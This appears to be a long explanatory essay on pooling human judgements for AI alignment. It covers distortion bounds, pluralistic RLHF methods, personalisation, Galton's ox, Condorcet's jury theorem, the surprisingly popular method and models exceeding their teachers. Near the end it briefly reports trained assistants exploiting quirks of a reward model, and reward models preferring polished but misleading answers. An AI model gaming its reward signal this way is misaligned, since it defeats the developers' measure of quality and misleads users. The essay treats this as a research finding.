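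Zhao and colleagues prove that no training method can avoid this problem if it relies only on comparisons, even with unlimited and perfectly accurate data. For any pre-trained model and any such method, there is some goal for which the result is worse than the best achievable model by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This is consistent with the more favourable results on distortion, because those rely on noise that reflects the strength of preferences. Zhao and colleagues doubt that such noise can help developers, who would have to know in advance how it relates to strength. That relationship also affects the size of the loss, which could grow in direct proportion to the number of strategies if the odds of choosing a response were proportional to its value rather than to an exponential of its value.

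Their practical example is backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck its work. Like strategy 3, this wastes effort when the model was right but is very valuable when it was wrong. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, the team paired a correct answer that included backtracking with one that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, a language model acting as the annotator, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases.

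This only partly supports their explanation of why training on comparisons might discourage careful reasoning. No people took part in the test, and both answers in each pair were correct, which excluded cases where backtracking would have corrected a wrong answer. Training on checkable answers, which is now standard for mathematics and code, rewards backtracking when it leads to a correct result. The problem is more likely to persist in open-ended work such as research reports or travel plans, where a person has to judge the outcome.

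Zhao and colleagues suggest two remedies. Annotators could declare a tie unless one answer was clearly better, which would remove the narrow wins in the table. Developers could also collect a few ratings of how good answers are. In theory, the number of ratings needed to keep the distortion below a fixed constant grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies. The ratings would have to mean the same thing across questions and, for a group of annotators, across people. That may be the harder condition to meet, given how much PRISM participants' scores for identical replies could vary.

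### What different aims would do with the same users

Several methods keep disagreement visible instead of reducing it to one score. They have different aims, which we can compare by asking what each method would give the two groups in the original example.

| Aim | Replies | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Always A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 |
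| Maximise average utility | Always B | 0.40 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Reproduce the split | A 60%, B 40% | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Do the best for the worst-off group | A 55%, B 45% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Personalise | Each group gets its favourite | 0.50 | 1 | 0.70 |

#### Two comparisons per person

Asking each person the same question twice can distinguish populations that single comparisons can't. With k at 20, A wins 53% of comparisons in both the divided population and the nearly indifferent one. If people answer independently each time, a person who sees the pair again makes the same choice about 87% of the time in the divided population and 50% of the time in the nearly indifferent one. The developer needs to know which answers came from the same person, but not who that person is.

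Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that two comparisons per person can be enough to work out how preferences vary across a population, if rewards are weighted sums of known features and some further conditions hold. The developer could then maximise any chosen measure of welfare, such as the average of people's utilities or their product, which favours even outcomes. For example, utilities of 2 and 2 have the same average as 3 and 1, but a higher product (4 against 3). In other theoretical work they cite, asking people to pick the best of three responses has similar advantages, and the time people take to answer can indicate how strongly they feel.

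This method can serve the average preference better than anonymous votes do, but it creates a political problem. Gölz and colleagues prove that additional comparisons don't improve the worst-case guarantee for any method that never favours a response that loses a majority vote against every alternative. To benefit from information about the strength of preferences in those cases, a developer must sometimes choose such a response. Some people would see that as a fair reflection of what is at stake, and others as ignoring the vote.

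#### Ranges, ensembles and juries

Distributional reward models, described earlier, estimate a range of scores for each response and need no extra data. Scoring each response by the average of its range estimates much the same thing as an ordinary reward model, while the cautious scoring that helped with jailbreaks gives more weight to objectors. A wide range indicates that the data conflict, but not who disagrees or whether the conflict comes from one undecided person.

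A reward ensemble keeps several complete sets of scores. Halpern and colleagues describe fitting one so that its members' combined choices match the observed vote shares. If 60% of annotators prefer A, members with 60% of the total weight score A higher. The developer needs reliable vote shares but no information about groups. The assistant can then present several answers or sample from the ensemble's members. Sampling reproduces the opinion distribution, but in the example it yields an average of only 0.44. The developer can also use the ensemble to draft a consensus statement, but the draft would be a prediction of what people might accept, made without any discussion among them.

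Jury learning, mentioned earlier as a possible way of giving annotators authority, requires labels linked to annotators and their backgrounds. It predicts the judgement of a jury whose makeup the developer chooses, so the result represents the wider population only if the developer chooses a representative jury. The method makes this choice explicit, but the developer still has to justify it.

#### Protecting the worst-off group

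MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a separate reward model for each group and then trains the assistant to make the lowest group reward as high as possible. The developer has to know which group each annotator belongs to or infer it by clustering their answers. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) tested the method on film reviews, where a majority preferred positive reviews and a minority preferred concise ones. The minority's results came close to the majority's only once the minority made up about 20% of the data. The method worked worst for smaller minorities, the groups it was most likely to be protecting, because they supplied too few comparisons for it to learn their preferences.

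Their alternative learns a shared set of features from everybody's comparisons, and uses each group's own comparisons only to learn how that group weights them. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, it improved on MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20% in win rate. The approach makes sense if a small group shares most of its tastes with everyone else. It would help less if the group cared about something that other people's comparisons didn't reveal.

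The worst-off group is also hard to identify, because comparisons fix a group's rewards only up to an added constant, and ranking the groups requires an assumption about where zero lies. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose ideal model would give the most varied answers. That could describe a group with weak preferences as well as a group in need. In the example, if the assistant always gives B, the worst-off people are the 60%, with a utility of 0.40. If theirs is raised to 0.45, the other 40% lose more than half of their utility. Maximizing the utility of the worst-off group gives every group a claim to some minimum, but it follows neither the majority's verdict nor the average preference.

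*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as a compromise, maximising average utility subject to a limit on how much any person or group may lose relative to a random choice between the options. In the example, a random choice gives the 60% a utility of 0.45 and the 40% a utility of 0.50. Always giving B reduces the 60%'s utility by only 0.05, so a limit of 0.05 allows it. A limit of zero would require an even mixture of A and B, since any other mixture leaves one group worse off than the random choice.

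Protecting the worst-off is a special case of the framework proposed by Wojtowicz and colleagues. They illustrate such rules with real people's preferences about kidney allocation, food distribution, language-model responses and moral dilemmas. The framework assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and it needs preferences for each individual or group, on a scale that allows comparison between them. For cases where people might exaggerate their preferences to gain influence, the researchers consider picking one participant at random and following that person's preferences, so that nobody gains by lying. In the example, this rule would choose A 60% of the time, which reproduces the distribution of opinion.

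#### Different answers for different users

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers should stop looking for one answer for all users. In the painkiller example, a model could give each user the style they want. To do this, a developer can store a compact description of each user's preferences, adjust a small part of the model for each user, or include the user's stated preferences and past conversations in the prompt. Gârbacea cites results in which personalised models beat ordinary ones by 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark for personalisation.

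Gârbacea calls personalisation a "Pareto improvement", meaning some users gain and nobody loses. That holds only if the system knows what each user wants. In the original example, perfect personalisation averages 0.70, only 0.06 more than always giving B. If the system misjudges both kinds of user equally often, it has to be right about 87% of the time to beat always giving B. Personalisation is more attractive when no single answer suits most people even moderately well, or when mistakes are easy to notice and correct, as mistakes in tone often are.

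A system that knows only which groups a user belongs to can still adapt to some extent. Because groups overlap, training a separate model for every combination of 20 groups could require about a million models. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm that avoids this. It keeps a mixture of responses for each group, combines the mixtures for the groups a user belongs to, and updates them after that user's single comparison. Every group then provably gets the distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives only to the population as a whole. The amount of data required grows slowly with the number of groups but increases as the smallest group shrinks.

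They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person for training and using held-out ratings to measure utility. For the worst-served group, the distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. This means the best fixed mixture for that group would have given it 8% more utility than the algorithm did, and 28% more than Nash learning. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than choosing among all the things an assistant might write. The benefit also depends on whether group membership predicts preferences. Brodkey and colleagues prove that if it doesn't, no method can improve on the general guarantee. Annotators' traits explained little of the variation in PluriHarms ratings, so demographic groups may help little with judgements of harm.

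Full personalisation serves each user individually instead of seeking a group-level judgement. PRISM's participants were divided about whether they wanted this. Gârbacea accepts that it could trap users in filter bubbles, entrench their existing values and make manipulation easier, and proposes keeping it within universal safety limits. Somebody still has to set those limits for everyone, as they do for any output that affects people other than the user. Two people who disagree about whether a model should explain how to make a weapon can't both get what they want, so a developer must again choose between the majority, the average and the worst-off.

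## When a pooled judgement is more accurate than its members

Choosing between the majority, the average and the worst-off matters when people want different things. People pool judgements about a fact because the result may be more accurate than most of the individual judgements. Research on this "wisdom of crowds" goes back to the eighteenth century, and most of it concerns questions with known answers, such as the weight of an ox or the height of a tower.

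### Galton's ox

At a livestock show in Plymouth in 1906, people paid sixpence each to write on a card what they thought a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, with prizes for the closest guesses. The statistician Francis Galton analysed the 787 legible cards in *Vox Populi* (1907). He took the median as the group's judgement because a majority would vote down any other guess as too high or too low. The median was 1,207 pounds and the dressed ox weighed 1,198, an error of 0.8%. Galton thought this "more creditable to the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment" than people might have expected.

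Both figures were slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's worksheets and found a median guess of 1,208 pounds and a true weight of 1,197, so the median was 11 pounds too high. The mean guess was 1,197 pounds, exactly the true weight. Half of the guesses lay between 1,162 and 1,236 pounds, so a typical entrant missed by 35 to 40 pounds.

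The median guess in Galton's data was much closer to the true weight than a typical entrant's guess, but it wasn't the closest. One entrant gave the exact weight, and Galton's percentiles imply that about 80 people came at least as close as the median did. People often exaggerate the result. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, for example, states that the median beat every individual guess.

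The makeup of the crowd is also unclear. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that the entrants were experts rather than ordinary people. Galton replied that there were too many entrants, and too many wild guesses, for most of them to be experts. But he admitted that he had no facts to test this and suggested that future cards ask for the entrant's occupation. The mean also had no error at all, which must be partly luck, and a single competition can't show how often crowds do this well.

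### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet had worked out a theory of such results for votes in 1785. His jury theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) presents it, has these premises:

- There are two options, and one of them is correct.
- Every voter has the same chance of choosing the correct option, and that chance is above 50%.
- The votes are independent, so learning that one voter is right doesn't change the chance that another is.

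If all of this holds, the chance that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 100%. Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³), and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The same calculation for larger groups gives:

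| Voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 51% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |

The theorem also applies to the case in the last column, where people are more often wrong than right about some kind of question, and adding voters makes the majority almost certain to be wrong. With more than two options, voters don't each need a better than 50% chance of being right. The most popular answer becomes reliable in large groups as long as each voter is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one.

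A majority vote can be very accurate even when advisers disagree. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that when 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet in 61% of cases at least two advisers are on each side. A close vote is still weak evidence. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6. If both options were equally likely to begin with, an 8–6 vote is exactly as informative as a 2–0 vote, because only the margin matters under these assumptions.

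Adding members can make a group less accurate if the new members know less. Suppose two people who are each right 60% of the time join an expert who is right 90% of the time. The majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, because the newcomers are sometimes both wrong and outvote the expert. The best rule for independent voters gives more weight to the more reliable ones, and in this example it would let the expert decide alone. Using this rule requires knowing which voters are more reliable.

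### Why an average beats the average guess

For numerical guesses, there is a result that needs no premises about competence or independence. It is called the diversity prediction theorem, and Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, use it to analyse their experiment. If the crowd's answer is the mean of its members' guesses, then

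crowd error = average individual error − variance of the guesses

Both errors are squared distances from the truth. The variance, called diversity in the theorem, is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 80, 110 and 125.

| | Guess | Squared distance from the truth | Squared distance from the mean guess |
|---|---|---|---|
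| Person 1 | 80 | 400 | 625 |
| Person 2 | 110 | 100 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 125 | 625 | 400 |
| Average | 105 | 375 | 350 |

The crowd's guess of 105 is off by 5, so its squared error is 25, which is 375 − 350.

The proof takes a few lines. Call a guess x, the mean guess m and the truth t. The error of a guess, x − t, is the sum of (x − m) and (m − t). Squaring the sum gives

(x − t)² = (x − m)² + 2(x − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

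Averaging over everyone in the crowd removes the middle term, because the distances above and below the mean cancel out. The average individual error therefore equals the variance plus the crowd error.

Since a variance can't be negative, the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average of its members' squared errors. Averaging is therefore a safe choice when nobody knows whose guess is best. In Galton's data, where the mean was exactly right, the entrants' average squared error equaled the variance of their guesses, about 3,800.

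Critics object to using the theorem as evidence that a more diverse group will be more accurate. The theorem is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any list of numbers, including random ones. If person 1 guesses 50 instead of 80, the variance triples from 350 to 1,050, but the mean is now 95, so the crowd's squared error is still 25. The extra diversity came entirely from person 1's worse guess, which also raised the average individual squared error to 1,075. Diversity and average individual error have equal weight in the formula, but changing one can also change the other. New members with different information may well improve a group, but to show that they do, a researcher has to compare the crowd's error before and after they join.

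The theorem also guarantees very little when everyone errs in the same direction. If the true value is 100 and the three people guess 120, 130 and 140, the crowd's squared error is 900, only slightly below the individual average of 967, and higher than the first person's error of 400.

### Shared error

Pooling judgements doesn't cancel the errors people share, and people can share errors without ever meeting. A secret ballot prevents voters from copying one another, but it doesn't make their votes independent in Condorcet's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several common causes that remain: voters may have heard the same witness, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room. If the witness lied convincingly, many voters will make the same mistake.

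A standard formula shows how much this costs. Let ρ be the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If each judge's error has variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation, the error of the average of n judges has variance

(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of k independent judges would have an error variance of σ² / k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the n correlated judges are worth:

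k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Judges | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between judges' errors, ρ, is 0.1, the average of 100 judges is about as accurate as the average of nine independent ones. Adding another 900 judges raises that equivalent number by less than one, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 10. If Galton's 787 entrants had made independent and unbiased guesses, their mean would typically have missed the ox's weight by about two pounds. With a correlation of 0.1, it would have missed by about 20. Galton's data can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because they cover only one ox and estimating a correlation between judges takes many questions.

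The formula applies exactly to averages of numbers but is only a rough guide for yes-or-no votes, since a majority's reliability can depend on more than the correlations between pairs of voters. Majority votes still have a similar limit on their accuracy. Suppose that on 80% of questions the available evidence points the right way and each voter has a 70% chance of being right, while on the other 20% the evidence is misleading and the chance is only 30%. Each voter is right 62% of the time overall. The majority of a large group will be right on almost all of the first kind of question and wrong on almost all of the second, so its accuracy levels off at 80%. It doesn't approach 100%, as it would under Condorcet's theorem if the voters' errors were independent, because adding voters doesn't correct misleading evidence that they all share.

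Unanimity is weaker evidence that a panel is right when its advisers share errors. Sasahara and colleagues point out that a unanimous panel looks the same whether everyone is right or everyone is wrong. If advisers err independently, a large panel will almost never be unanimously wrong, but shared errors can make this much more common.

### Seeing other people's answers, and discussing them

Lorenz and colleagues tested what happens when people learn each other's guesses. They recruited 144 students in Zurich, in 12 sessions of 12 students each, and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime. Each student answered every question five times, without talking to the others, and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw nothing for two of the questions, the group's average for another two, and everyone's guesses for the other two.

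When students could see others' guesses, their own guesses converged and they became more confident, but the crowd's error hardly changed. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of guesses, so a person consulting the group would have been more likely to be misled.

These results are less damaging than the paper's title suggests. According to the diversity prediction theorem, if the variance falls and the crowd error stays about the same, the average individual error must have fallen. Students who saw other people's guesses therefore got closer to the truth on average. But the group lost the wide spread of guesses from which an outsider could have seen how uncertain the answer was.

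The first-round answers, which students gave before seeing anyone else's, also show that the accuracy of a pooled judgement depends heavily on the kind of average. Students often got the order of magnitude wrong, and a few huge guesses pulled the ordinary mean far above the truth. For the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, which was 198, the mean was 838 and the median 170. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so limits the effect of huge ones, was 174. Overall, the geometric mean was closer to the truth than individual guesses were in 77% of cases, compared with 21% for the ordinary mean. Yet it was too low on all six questions, by 12% to 55%, so the students had shared errors even before they had any contact with each other.

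Discussion can have a different effect from merely seeing numbers. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked an audience of 5,180 people eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Everyone first answered alone. Groups of five then had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions, and finally everyone answered all eight again alone. The main comparisons used the 280 groups with complete answers.

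The average of four group answers had an error 49% smaller than the average of all 1,400 first answers from these people. Individuals' own answers had 31% less error after the discussion. Answering a second time doesn't explain this, because the averages of people's answers to the four questions they had not discussed improved by less than 3%.

Navajas and colleagues checked whether the groups had simply used a better way of averaging, such as ignoring extreme guesses or deferring to the most confident member. None of the seven rules they simulated did as well as the real groups. In a smaller laboratory experiment with 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their agreement. When someone explains how they estimated the height of a tower, the others can find mistakes that they couldn't find from the number alone.

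Keeping the groups separate also helped, because one group's mistake didn't spread to the rest. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, so averaging across groups could still cancel errors. The average of five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of every first answer in the auditorium.

This is strong evidence, but only for questions with numerical answers that people can partly reason out, and the groups discussed only four of them. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) cites replications of the small-group result in people, as well as studies in which social influence led to herding. One explanation for these conflicting findings, from *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, is that the effect depends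 on how people's guesses are spread out before they interact.

### When the majority is wrong but some people know better

Sometimes only a minority of a crowd knows the correct answer, so a majority vote gets it wrong. Most people asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania say yes, because it is a large and famous city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way to identify the minority's answer as the right one without looking it up.

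In the "surprisingly popular" method, people answer a yes-or-no question and also predict what percentage of others will say yes. The method selects the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. People who think it is expect nearly everyone to agree with them. People who know the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outnumbered, because they can see why others would make the mistake. The average prediction for yes is therefore very high, the actual share of yes votes is lower, and the method selects no, which is correct.

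Prelec and colleagues use a model to show why the extra question is necessary. They compare the Philadelphia question with one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. In the model, people know how common yes votes would be if the answer were yes and how common they would be if it were no, but they don't know which is the case. Each person treats their own hunch as evidence and works out the probabilities correctly. Their numbers imply the following:

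| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who vote no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels but different correct answers, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence could get both right, however many people took part. The predictions provide the information needed to distinguish the two questions.

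The team tested the surprisingly popular method on 490 questions, and it made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was largest for questions about state capitals, at 48%. Another test asked people to judge the prices of twentieth-century artworks, which they tend to guess too low because most art is cheap. For a work worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of correctly putting it above $30,000, but the majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. These real judges followed the pattern in the last column of the Condorcet table. The method corrected for the low guesses by accepting a high price when only about a quarter of the panel voted for one.

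The method depends on people having some idea of what others think. In MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds*, the economist Aurélien Baillon notes that if participants have no idea and guess 50%, the surprisingly popular answer is the same as the majority's. Something close to this may have happened in the general-knowledge test, the only one to use Mechanical Turk workers. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% on 81% of its questions, compared with 22% of those in the other tests, and errors fell by only 14%. The method also can't help if the evidence has misled everyone, because there is no informed minority to find.

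### Questions of value

All of these results compare a group's answer with a correct one. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in a chapter also called *Jury Theorems*, describe the existence of an objectively correct option as the main metaphysical assumption behind such theorems. That option must also be correct independently of the vote. If "the best response" just means the one most annotators choose, the majority is right by definition, which is no evidence that its judgement is accurate.

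Matters of taste fail this condition because pooling has no error to reduce. Popularity can even set the standard by which people judge. Lorenz and colleagues cite an experiment with an artificial music market in which almost any song of average quality could become a hit once listeners saw how often others had downloaded it.

It is harder to tell whether the theorems apply to moral questions. They might, because they don't require moral truths that exist apart from human beings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, moral facts constructed by a society would also suffice, as long as the society constructed them before the vote. Whether a remark counts as an insult in a certain community could be such a fact. But someone could accept the community's verdict on that and still think its standard is unjust.

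In another approach, people vote for the option they judge to be better for themselves. They can be right or wrong about this, and the correct group answer is the option that is better for most people. Under premises like Condorcet's, the majority becomes more likely to choose that option as the group grows. This gives voting on some policies a factual basis, but like any majority vote, it does not account for how strongly the result affects each person.

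Many moral disagreements also depend partly on facts, such as how many overdoses would result if an assistant discussed drug doses. Pooling could improve the group's estimate of that number, even if it can't settle how to weigh the overdoses against the benefits of open information.

One argument against going further is that there may be no moral facts for a group to find. The economist Duncan Black, who rediscovered Condorcet's work in the 1950s, rejected the idea of an independent standard of correctness even for elections. A more practical obstacle is that voters may be answering different questions. In a presidential election, some may judge who would best promote the public good and others who would best satisfy citizens' preferences, and a vote that mixes the two has no single standard of correctness. A similar problem arises when annotators interpret "helpful" differently.

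Even if there are moral facts, the other premises are doubtful. The philosopher John Rawls questioned whether votes could be independent enough, and people who grew up with the same religion, schools and newspapers seem especially likely to make the same moral mistakes. David Estlund defends democracy partly because he thinks it tends to make good decisions, but he rejects Condorcet's assumption that voters do better than chance. Majorities in many past societies accepted slavery, and polling more of their members would have produced the same result.

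Discussion may help people agree, but it doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) found that mediation helped small groups reach consensus on divisive moral issues, and that people who were confident in moderate opinions were important to this. The researchers measured agreement, but they had no answer key, as they had for the Eiffel Tower, to test whether the groups that agreed were right. The surprisingly popular method has the same limitation. Prelec and colleagues say it could handle disputes about artistic merit, but their test with artworks used market prices, which they could look up.

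The theorems can therefore support a moral conclusion only if there is already reason to think that the voters are better than chance on that question and don't all share the same blind spot. Contested moral questions, unlike medical ones, have no agreed answers to test annotators against, so a developer can't tell whether adding annotators would make the majority more or less likely to be right.

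## Whether training on many people's labels makes a model more accurate than they are

Training a language model on many people's answers can have the same effect as taking a vote, even though nobody counts the votes. Suppose a question has three possible answers and A is correct. Half of a large crowd choose A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. A model fitted to their answers learns these percentages, because any other prediction would increase its average loss. If it then gives each answer as often as the crowd did, it is right half the time, the same as a randomly chosen member of the crowd.

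Developers can make a model's choices more or less predictable by changing the sampling temperature. At temperature T, the software raises each choice's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Temperature | A (correct) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.2 | 91.9% | 7.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.01% |

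As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives A, the answer that would win a plurality vote. But if 45% of people had chosen B and only 30% had chosen the correct answer, A, lowering the temperature this far would take the model from being right 30% of the time to never being right. Like a vote, it would then repeat popular mistakes, such as naming Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania.

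### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a model can outperform every expert it imitates. They proved that it can't do so at a temperature of 1 if every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, because the model then behaves like the average expert. For example, if three experts are right 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, the model is right 50% of the time. At a low temperature, the model outperforms the best expert if and only if always giving the most probable answer would do so.

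They tested this on chess, using models with 50 million parameters trained to continue written records of games. The website Lichess supplied about a billion games from 2023. The training data did not include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. For each model, the team kept only games by players below a certain rating, then measured the model's rating in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

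At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of about 1,500. At a temperature of 1, neither model outperformed the players it was trained on. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not outperform its players at any temperature.

The gains came mostly from a few positions. In 100 games played by the 1,000-rated model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by an average of 2.2 percentage points per move, but by more than five in some positions. The model played Stockfish's top-ranked move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. We would expect this pattern if weak players mostly choose reasonable moves and each occasionally makes a different blunder.

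Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its training games were less diverse. They measured how much players' moves varied in common positions and found that the variety fell as the rating limit rose. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500 player doesn't resemble a 2,000 player in the same way. The explanation is plausible, but the three datasets differed in skill as well as diversity, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The researchers could measure diversity only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excluded most of the middle of the game.

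That gap also matters for the comparison with voting, because most positions are unique after about 15 moves, and with only one recorded move there is no majority to take. The model must be pooling moves from positions it treats as similar. Zhang and colleagues proved that a model trained on only one expert's answers can outperform that expert if the expert makes mistakes at random, because the mistakes are scattered and the correct answer keeps recurring.

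The effect removes errors, but they say it offers no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

### Three ways past the experts

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this route denoising and add two others, selection and generalisation. They tested all three by training small language models on text that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world, then asking the models to complete factual statements. The world's facts linked invented people, places and occupations. Each expert knew some of these facts and, in the first two experiments, also held some false beliefs.

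| Route | What it requires | What each expert knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising | Experts make different mistakes | 20% of the facts | Over 80% correct with 100 experts |
| Selection | Experts write more about what they know | 1% or 10% of the facts | Nearly 100% correct with enough experts |
| Generalisation | The model learns to combine facts | One topic | 34% correct on questions that no expert could answer |

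Denoising worked even though each expert was wrong about 80% of the facts. Their wrong answers were scattered over many possibilities, so the true answer was usually the most common one. As in the chess experiment, the effect depended on a low temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model was only about as accurate as the experts.

Selection can work without a low temperature, even when people share misconceptions. Suppose two experts are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 50% on the other's, averaging 70%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, a model that copies the text is right 82% of the time on both (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5). If they write equally often about both subjects, the model is right only 70% of the time. In the experiments, accuracy rose as experts kept more closely to their own subjects.

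For generalisation, the model had to link facts from different experts. For example, a question might ask where a bridge's architect was born, when one expert knows who designed the bridge and another knows where that architect was born. The model was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for shortcuts based on which names tend to occur together. More varied phrasing raised the model's accuracy to 37%. It got more than 60% right when it could write out the intermediate step, but naming the architect first turns the problem back into selection, because each step then needs only a fact that some expert knows.

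These experts were highly idealised. In the denoising experiment their errors were independent by design, and in the generalisation experiment they made no errors. Abreu and colleagues say that non-experts often share misconceptions.

### From imitating answers to learning preferences

Both papers study models that imitate people's answers. In RLHF, annotators instead usually choose between answers that a model wrote, and someone who couldn't have written either may still recognise the better one. A trained assistant can therefore write better than its annotators without judging better than they do. The reward model, which learns to judge answers from the annotators' choices, is the part of RLHF most similar to the chess experiment.

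Denoising carries over to reward models. If annotators pick the more accurate of two responses 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the reward model learns to score that response higher every time, though only slightly, and strong optimisation makes the assistant choose it almost always. When the starting model gives all responses equal probability, the penalty setting β works exactly like a temperature, because each response's probability in the solution given in the first section is then proportional to exp(r/β).

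With more than two responses, training can favour a response other than the majority's first choice. In the earlier example with five annotators, three rank response B first and two rank R first, but R has the higher Borda score. A model that imitated the annotators' first choices would give B at a low temperature. A reward model gives R the higher score, and with β at 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the assistant would give R about 96% of the time. If the question had a correct answer and it was B, most of the annotators would have found it, and strong optimisation would lead the assistant away from it. If R were correct, the reward model would do better than the majority vote.

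The comparison with temperature also fails when training pushes the assistant towards responses unlike those the annotators saw. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes splitting the annotators' comparisons in two and fitting a reward model to each half. The researchers trained assistants against one reward model and scored them with the other as a check. The two scores rose together at first, but later the second was lower than the first. By then the assistants were exploiting quirks of the first reward model that the second didn't share. Lowering the temperature of an imitating model carries less of this risk, because it only favours answers that were already likely.

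Selection applies less well to preference training because annotators usually judge whatever the developer gives them. People who know about medicine therefore have no more influence on medical comparisons than anyone else, unless the developer arranges it. Anthropic's crowd workers chose their own conversation topics, but people ask an assistant about things they don't know at least as often as things they do.

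### Anthropic's bet on the crowd

Anthropic's 2022 project relied on denoising more openly than most, and its researchers appealed to the "wisdom of the crowd". They checked workers' writing rather than labels, and hoped that varied data would work as well as a smaller dataset with heavier checking. The labels were noisy, at least by the researchers' standards, since researchers and crowd workers agreed on only 63% of about 320 comparisons.

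Some results suggest that training removed part of this noise. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did, although it learned only from the workers' choices. It also scored 86% on a separate set of comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, for which another team had reported an average human score of 75%. The first difference is small and comes from a sample the researchers suspected was unrepresentative. In both cases, accuracy also means agreement with Anthropic's own judgement.

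On the helpfulness data, the reward model's predicted percentages closely matched how often workers preferred each response, as the mechanism requires. Its worst mistakes were confidently preferring polished but misleading responses to ones that admitted ignorance. Pooling more labels wouldn't correct a preference for polish if most annotators share it.

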